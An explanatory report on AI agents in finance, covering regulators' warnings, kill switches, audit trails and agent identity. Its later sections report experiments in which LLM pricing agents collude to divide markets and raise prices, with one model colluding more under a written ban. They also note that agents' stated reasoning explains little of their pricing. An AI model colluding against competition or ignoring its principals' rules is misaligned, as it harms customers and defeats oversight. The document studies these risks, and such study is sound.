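The Bank of England has strengthened its warnings as agents have improved, though not in response to a crash caused by agents. Jonathan Hall, a former investment banker on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, raised the subject in 2024. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) discussed "deep trading agents", programs that could change their own strategies and that traders would only partly understand. Kitco (2024) reported his concern that they might collude in ways people would struggle to detect, learn to profit from instability, or cope badly with a crisis. He wanted firms to test them extensively against one another before using them.

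In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank later told the same committee that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and that its Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. By November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

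These statements are consistent. Hall could reasonably have seen little danger in 2025, when firms barely used such agents to trade, and still have expected danger if they started. But the warnings are based on simulations and on how fast the technology is improving, because there was still very little autonomous AI trading to observe.

In the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in late November, the FPC judged that agents become more likely to act against the aims of the people who built or use them as they take on more complex tasks with less human involvement. It said recent incidents had shown this both for single agents and for several working together. The committee called for strict limits on what agents can access, close monitoring and rigorous testing. It treated these risks as operational, alongside hacking and computer failures. The concern that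 agents in markets might all respond to similar information at once appears in the same month's assessment of financial stability, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

The recent price falls that the committee could explain had more familiar causes. After the American midterm elections, some hedge funds that had borrowed to buy AI companies' shares sold them and made the fall worse. In South Korea, selling by leveraged exchange-traded funds had a similar effect. Such a fund might promise investors twice the market's daily return, so with $100 of their money it holds $200 of shares. If the market falls 10%, the fund loses $20 and its investors have $80 left. It still holds $180 of shares but should hold only $160, so it has to sell $20 worth into a falling market. Anyone who knows the fund's size can calculate in advance how much it would have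 to sell after a given fall. For now, the automatic selling that most visibly worries the committee follows a rule that people can read.

### Approving every action

Breeden doubted that firms could rely on a human in the loop, a person who must approve an agent's action before it takes effect. She said that requiring approval for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic" in a financial system that may soon operate more autonomously, faster and at greater scale. A simple calculation supports her view. If a company's agents made 10,000 payments a day and someone spent 30 seconds checking each, the checks would take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. In trading, a 30-second wait would usually make the order pointless.

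A company could instead require approval only for payments above a certain amount, which is roughly what the 22% of firms with conditional approval do. This would catch a single disastrous payment but not 9,000 purchases that each cost 1% too much. An employee who looked at any one of those purchases would probably approve it.

British regulators also rely on making a named person responsible. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that senior managers would be accountable under existing rules for what agents do. In 2024, 84% of firms using AI had someone accountable for their approach to it, but responsibility was often split, with most firms naming at least three people or bodies. Accountability gives managers a good reason to learn how their systems work but doesn't enable them to do so. A manager who cannot get that knowledge from a supplier may collect more written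 assurances instead.

Supervisors used to ask whether each firm could use its models well. Breeden thinks they now also have to ask whether anyone can observe and contain what the firms' agents do together. A survey of individual firms cannot show this, even if every firm answers honestly.

### Skills that fade with disuse

People who watch a machine do their job may gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person does the job only when it is unusually difficult, and with little recent practice.

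People also cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. And if the machine was installed because it decides faster or weighs more information than a person can, the person supervising it cannot check each decision in time, only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant could usually draw on experience of running it by hand, which their successors would lack. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

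Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. These were experienced specialists, and they seem to have become worse at the unaided task within months.

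The study was not a controlled trial, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference. The clinics also did far more examinations in total after they introduced it, and tired doctors might miss more. A trial that randomly gave the AI to only some doctors, then tested all of them without it, would separate these explanations.

The loss would be harder to detect in a market. The clinics still did some examinations without AI, and it was clear whether a doctor had found an adenoma. A trading firm rarely has a comparable day without its programs, and a trader's profit over three months depends heavily on luck. Traders' experience can also go out of date even if they forget none of it. Someone who traded skilfully against people in 1995 and has practised every week since might still be unable to cope in a market full of agents.

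Losing the skill to do a job is different from losing the ability to explain how someone or something else does it. The economists who worked out how high-frequency trading firms race one another in London did not need to be able to win those races themselves. Bainbridge's argument and the Polish results are relevant mainly to control, because they suggest that a firm could switch off its agents and then find that its staff could not do the work. They are less relevant to whether an investigator with good records could explain what the agents had done.

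When Knight Capital collapsed in 2012, its staff could probably have understood the forgotten trading code within a few days, but they had less than an hour to stop it.

### Reviewing twice as much work

Even people who keep their skills have limited time. Suppose a company orders its programmers to double their output with AI. Each then proposes twice as many code changes, and the share the company later has to reverse does not rise.

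This would be partly good news about the quality of the code. If the company used to reverse 2 out of 100 changes, it would now reverse 4 out of 200, so the number of mistakes would still double. Reversals also measure only whether someone noticed a problem caused by a change, not whether the people who approved it could explain what it did. A reviewer who spent four hours a day on 12 changes had 20 minutes for each, but would have only ten with 24 changes. If the AI's code is good enough, a reviewer could stop reading closely and the share of changes reversed might stay the same.

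Unlike purchasing managers, programmers can also test a change before using it and usually restore the old version if it fails. A completed trade is normally final, and a slightly overpriced order for packaging produces no error message. If reviewers struggle to keep up with software, they will probably find it harder to keep up with agents that buy and sell.

Supervisors are also short of time, and some plan to respond in the same way. The FCA wants to become an "agentic regulator", using AI to automate more of its supervision and to step in faster, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. This may be the only practical way to examine millions of automated decisions, and it could reveal patterns that no official would find by hand. But officials might also come to understand the market mainly through summaries written by software, much as Christiano feared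 when he imagined automated systems correcting other automated systems.

Nobody has yet measured whether traders, buyers or supervisors understand less than they did before they began to use agents. Asking firms to rate their own understanding every two years will not establish this, particularly when the questions and the firms keep changing. A better survey would pick a real decision by one of a firm's agents, ask the person in charge what would have changed it, and then rerun the agent with that change to check the answer. Repeating this with the same firms could show whether their understanding of single decisions was declining, but not whether they understood what their agents were doing together.

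## Measures to keep automated markets explainable and stoppable

After the 2010 Flash Crash, American regulators worked on better ways to stop a market and to explain afterwards what had happened. New automatic halts were running within about three years, but a database that would let investigators trace every order took 14 years.

### Halts for a share, a market or a firm

The smallest halt covers one company's shares. Exchanges average the share price over the previous five minutes and block trades too far from that average, usually more than 5% for a large company. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. When the cheapest offer drops to $95, buyers have 15 seconds to take everything on sale at that price. If they don't, trading in the shares stops for five minutes, and their main exchange then holds an auction to find a new price. These limits would have blocked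 the one-cent trades in Accenture.

Falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close trigger market-wide halts. A fall of 7% or 13% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 5,000 the previous day, the halts would come at 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after heavy selling in China, and the price bands halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, according to SEC staff. Most of the halts were in funds. A market maker prices a fund by adding up the value of the shares inside it, and trades those shares to limit its own risk. That morning some of the shares had halted and others had not yet opened, so many market makers stopped bidding for the funds. The funds' prices then hit their own bands, which halted trading in the funds too. One fund that holds the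 S&P 500 companies in equal amounts briefly lost more than 40%, though the shares inside it had fallen far less.

A rule that protected each share separately had therefore helped break the link between the shares and the funds. The exchanges later changed the reopening auctions so that a share stays closed while the permitted price range widens in steps until buyers and sellers can agree. They could make this change without a complete explanation of the morning's events because anyone could see that funds were reopening at prices that triggered new halts.

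Market-wide halts stopped American trading four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But the exchanges were partly judging their own rules, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved without the halts. China fared worse in January 2016 with a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. When trading resumed after a pause, investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell, and the market soon reached the 7% limit. Economists call this rush the magnet effect, and the narrow gap between China's two thresholds probably made it stronger. Regulators dropped the rule after four trading days.

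A kill switch stops a single firm from trading by cancelling its waiting orders and blocking new ones. An employee can trigger it, or it can trigger automatically when the firm's trading passes a preset limit. Knight Capital had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up in 2012, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm lost $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a switch that acted after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

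A kill switch does not sell what the firm has already bought. It can leave the firm worse off if it stops a program after it has bought shares in one market but before it has made the matching sale in another.

### Agents that act before anyone can escalate

Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second. If an employee had needed five minutes to reach a manager with the authority to stop it, the router would have made over 400,000 more trades.

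The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the same worry about newer agents at a February meeting of banks, technology companies and academics. Members thought agents might act too quickly for kill switches, circuit breakers and the usual chain of escalation to work. Some also feared that a kill switch could cause damage, for example by shutting down a faulty system that other firms needed for payments. Others asked whether these problems were new, since trading programs have acted faster than people for years. The reply was that AI systems can respond differently to the same situation, and that firms may use them on a much larger scale.

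That reply is only partly convincing, since Knight's router ran predictable code and still acted faster than its staff could respond. Variable behaviour matters more for testing, because an agent may pass a test one day and fail the same test the next.

Members suggested that firms might need "predefined circuit breakers" for some high-risk uses of AI. The minutes do not describe one, but such a breaker could respond to an agent's conduct instead of a market price. A purchasing agent might stop when it places three times its usual daily orders, pays a supplier it has never used, or starts running on a new version of its model. The last trigger would also help with members' complaint that suppliers change their models at short notice. The firm could then rerun a few hundred past decisions on the new version before letting it spend money.

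Circuit breakers that stop an agent when its behavior changes suddenly would miss one that had always overpaid by 1%. An update to a shared model could also trip many firms' breakers at once and leave a market short of buyers, as automatic pauses helped to do in the 2010 flash crash. Supervisors would therefore need to know which firms' breakers respond to the same event, and each firm would need a simpler fallback for when its agent stops.

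### Building the Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of trading records, within three weeks of the Flash Crash. Investigators at the time had to combine records from different exchanges and brokers, which was slow and caused errors. The CAT links these records automatically. When a pension fund sends its broker a large order, the broker reports receiving it and then reports each smaller order it sends out to fill it. The exchanges report what happened to those smaller orders. The software uses identifiers in the reports to connect the original order to every resulting trade, change and cancellation.

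According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the commission adopted the consolidated audit trail rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for carrying it out in 2016. The exchanges' first contractor missed its deadlines, and they replaced it in 2019. They declared the system complete in July 2024.

The 2016 plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) assumed 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. Its 2025 budget was over $248 million, compared with an original estimate of $55.8 million a year. The plan implied a cost of about $3.80 per million records, while the later figures imply about $1.60 per million events. The overrun therefore came more from growth in trading messages than from a higher cost per message, although computing also became cheaper over the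 period. The exchanges cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

Privacy caused as much trouble for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) as cost did. The original design would have stored investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The SEC let the exchanges leave out the most sensitive details in 2020 and removed the rest by January 2026. The American Securities Association, an industry group that had fought the CAT in court, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A leak of SEC case files strengthened the group's case in July and prompted an investigation by the agency's inspector general (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*).

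The Consolidated Audit Trail still gives each customer a code, so investigators can follow one trader across several brokers without knowing who it is. That is enough to explain a crash, but to charge someone with a crime, investigators have to ask the brokers for a name.

A less noticed cost-saving measure may do more to make automated trading hard to explain. In a June letter to the SEC, Better Markets (2026) complained that the CAT now deletes data more than three years old, although the usual time limit for securities fraud cases is five years. Three years is also very short for studying gradual change. A researcher who wanted to know whether trading programs had become harder to explain since 2024 would start losing the earliest records in 2027.

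On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT from the exchanges and funding it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would still report much the same information, but directly to the commission or its contractor. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that large exchanges and trading firms support public funding, and that the SEC will take comments until 25 January 2027. Seven months before the proposal, the commission had asked the public whether it should abolish the CAT.

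### Whether it has shortened an inquiry

There is no good evidence yet that the CAT has made any inquiry faster. A letter from Better Markets defends it with three cases in which SEC staff used CAT data: a $47 million scheme to trade ahead of an asset manager's orders, a spoofer who made over $380,000, and two men accused of insider trading worth more than $2 million. The spoofing case is the most persuasive, because spoofing relies on cancelled orders and the older system of requests to brokers covers only completed trades. But the letter gives no figure for the time saved in any of the cases.

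Large market events are also poor evidence of whether the CAT speeds up investigations. SEC staff took about four months to report on the 2015 halts, without the CAT. They took about nine months to report on the January 2021 trading in GameStop, a video game retailer whose shares small investors had driven up (Markets Media, *SEC Reports on GameStop*, 2021). The two reports are hard to compare because the CAT was only partly built in 2021 and the GameStop report also explained share and options trading to the public. The SEC could learn more by comparing how long its staff took to reconstruct similar spoofing schemes before and after the CAT was complete.

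Even a perfect CAT would leave gaps in the record of the events that most need explaining. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would not have recorded the E-mini sale at the centre of the 2010 dispute. Under the November proposal, most firms' clocks could be up to 50 milliseconds out, so two firms' records could disagree by a tenth of a second, long enough for thousands of London's races. Finally, the CAT records what a program did but not the rule or model that made it do so.

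Outsiders cannot use data from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In *Government in the Dark*, SIFMA, the trade group for American securities firms, objects that the SEC has based proposed rules on CAT data that nobody else can check, even in anonymised form. The objection has merit, although SIFMA has an interest in resisting those rules. Independent researchers with their own data corrected and complicated the official account of the Flash Crash. If only the SEC can see the records, the public cannot test its explanation.

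### Sealed and open agent economies

Halts and audit trails were added to existing markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ask whether people could instead design markets for AI agents from the start. They classify these markets by whether they are planned or arise spontaneously as people adopt agents, and by how open to or sealed off from the human economy they are.

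"Virtual Agent Economies" predicts that a spontaneous and very open agent economy will emerge unless somebody intervenes. Agents would join the existing economy, so a failure among them could immediately reach people's savings and suppliers. A planned, completely sealed market would contain any failure, but it would be useless except for experiments, because nothing the agents made could leave it. A spontaneous market might be partly sealed by accident if agents and people found it awkward to pay each other, but that protection would last only until a company made such payments easy.

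Tomašev and colleagues focus mainly on deliberately planned markets with controlled links to the wider economy. Agents could, for example, use a special currency that people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. Suppose agents hold 10 million credits worth a dollar each, and owners can convert no more than 2% a day. If a fault distorts the agents' prices on Monday, at most $200,000 can leave the market before Tuesday, and people have a day to find out what happened.

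The owners would know about the conversion limit too, so at the first sign of trouble they would rush to convert their credits before others did, like investors withdrawing from a weak fund. If a bank accepted credits as security for loans, a collapse in their value would spread outside the market even if conversion were slow. Traders who had borrowed against USDe lost positions this way in October 2025, when its price fell on one exchange.

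Sealing off a market also requires nearly everyone's cooperation. A retailer that keeps its own agents in a closed market gains little unless its suppliers and banks do the same, and it gives up whatever profit the open market offers. The researchers think this is why an open, unplanned market is the likely outcome. They suggest that regulators might decide industry by industry, and require agents in riskier fields to prove themselves in a sealed market first.

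A seal alone does not make a market explainable. Planning might, because the designers of a new market can require every agent to keep usable records from its first trade. This is far easier than persuading advertising companies to match their files years later.

### Knowing which agent acted

The researchers who studied x402 payments found that records are of little use if nobody can tell whose agent made them. A related proposal by Tomašev and other colleagues would give each agent a permanent cryptographic identity. The agent would sign its orders and payments with a secret key. Anyone could check a signature against the matching public key, but only a holder of the secret key could produce it. A register would link the public key to the agent's principal.

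Trading firms in Europe must already tell regulators which person or algorithm was responsible for each investment decision. An investigator can therefore separate one program's trades from all the others a large bank made that day.

To help explain an agent's actions, the register would need to contain more than a name. The most useful additions would be the model version, its instructions at the time, and the date of every change to either. The firm could keep the instructions secret and publish only a digest, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Changing one word would produce a different digest, so the firm could not later show investigators an altered version without being detected. The supplier would also have to keep old models available.

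Even when every agent has a registered identity, one principal can register 50 agents that appear to be competitors, unless the register checks who is behind them. Identities can also be stolen, since anyone who copies an agent's secret key can sign as that agent. An identity is useful for establishing who acted, but finding out why requires someone who can test the agent.

### Rules against collusion among language models

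Two experiments in 2026 tested whether outside rules can make LLM sellers compete. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used two sellers and two products. Each seller can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each seller. A product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it on sale. If the sellers compete in both products, each price settles at about $63 and each seller earns about $1,444 a round. If they divide the market and each sells only its cheaper product, prices rise to $70 and each earns $1,800.

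The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements, using three models in six pairings. With no rules, the sellers divided the market severely in 50% of runs. When their instructions banned collusion, the rate was 44.4%, though one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than without it. The rate fell to 5.6% in the third arrangement, in which ordinary software monitored the quantities and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions.

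The fines deter collusion if the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty is at least the gain from colluding. In the example, that gain is $356 a round. If the software catches a seller half the time, a 35% fine on $1,800 costs the seller $315 on average, which is too little, while a 75% fine costs $675, which is enough.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the software penalized much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. Sellers could have learned to avoid appearing to divide the market while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that competition increased, but the fines account for part of the drop.

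Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices directly by putting two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 in the market Fish and colleagues had used, with the profit version of the instructions. He ran each rule seven times and measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Rule | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
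|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden deduction for overcharging | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The deduction grew the longer a seller overcharged. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had recognised a penalty. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but an extra competitor normally lowers prices, and it also lowered the competitive price used for the comparison from about 1.47 to 1.38.

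The warning helped more here than the written ban did in the other experiment, but with seven runs of one model, that difference could easily be due to chance. The results of both experiments still favour rules that change what a seller earns over rules that only tell it how to behave.

A real regulator would have trouble copying the hidden deduction, because it depends on knowing the competitive price. Garra could calculate that price from the formula for customers' demand, but nobody has such a formula for a street of petrol stations. The method can also correct a market while leaving owners with less understanding of it. A shopkeeper whose agent kept lowering its prices would notice the missing profit, but the reason would be hidden from both her and the agent.

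### Explanations that people can check

Supervisors already receive more data than people can read. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech in June, Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, said that the regulator handles a billion rows of data a day. At one row a second, a person reading nonstop would need almost 32 years to finish one day's data. Rathi also said that the regulator is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring markets.

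AI could also help explain what it finds. It might search millions of orders for the moment when buyers withdrew, or build a simulation of the financial system in which officials could replay a crash with one firm removed. Project Logos, the central banks' planned simulation of LLM portfolio managers, is a small step toward such a simulation.

Officials could end up accepting explanations they can't check. A simulation can reproduce a past crash for the wrong reasons, and an LLM's account of its own reasoning is no safer to rely on. One member of the Bank of England's consortium suggested that such reasoning could help people trace how a decision developed, but the reasoning written by GPT-4 pricing agents explained only a small part of their high prices.

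People can check an AI system's explanation of a market failure without following every step of its analysis. If the system concludes that 12 firms stopped buying because their programs shared a volatility limit, officials can ask for the 12 limits and see whether they match. They can also hide known faults in a test market and count how many the system finds and how often it identifies something that wasn't at fault. The best test of a simulated copy of the real market is to publish its predictions before the next upheaval, because a copy that had only been adjusted to fit old crashes would probably predict badly.

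Someone who could ask a market simulation any question about what would have changed a crash, and had good reason to trust the answers, would have most of what understanding requires. They would lose that if the supplier withdrew the system, or if the market changed so much that the system's past accuracy was no longer a reason to trust it. Officials therefore need to keep checking some cases by hand, including ones where the system seems obviously right.

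### The price of going slower

All these measures require money or time, and some of that burden falls on the people they are meant to protect. An investor trying to sell a fund on 24 August 2015 might have found trading in it repeatedly halted, then sold at a terrible price when trading briefly resumed. Brokers pass much of their record-keeping costs on to customers. Better Markets points out that the CAT's costs are tiny compared with the securities industry's pre-tax income, which was over $75 billion in 2024. The CAT's 2025 budget was about a third of 1% of that. The industry can therefore afford the CAT, but this comparison doesn't establish whether its benefits justify the cost.

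Nobody has measured what it would cost an economy to delegate more slowly, but a single firm can make a rough estimate. Suppose a company buys $100 million of supplies a year and saves 1.5% by letting agents negotiate, the saving Walmart reported in its first trial. Keeping human buyers for 5% of its purchases would cost it $75,000 a year in lost savings, plus perhaps two salaries. Those buyers would still know the suppliers, and the company could compare their prices with the agents' prices. Without them, it might not notice that the agents had begun to overpay by 1%, which would cost almost $1 million a year.

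People are too slow to take over in high-frequency trading, so firms would have to rely on automatic limits and good records. A firm that spent more on either than its competitors could lose business to them.

Firms may also profit from caution. Rathi wants Britain to adopt AI in finance quickly, yet he expects investors to hesitate before delegating important decisions to systems they don't understand. If he is right, firms that can explain their agents will find customers more easily. That incentive depends on customers recognizing when an explanation is reassuring but inaccurate. They may find this difficult, since sellers in Project Deal were about equally satisfied with good and bad bargains.
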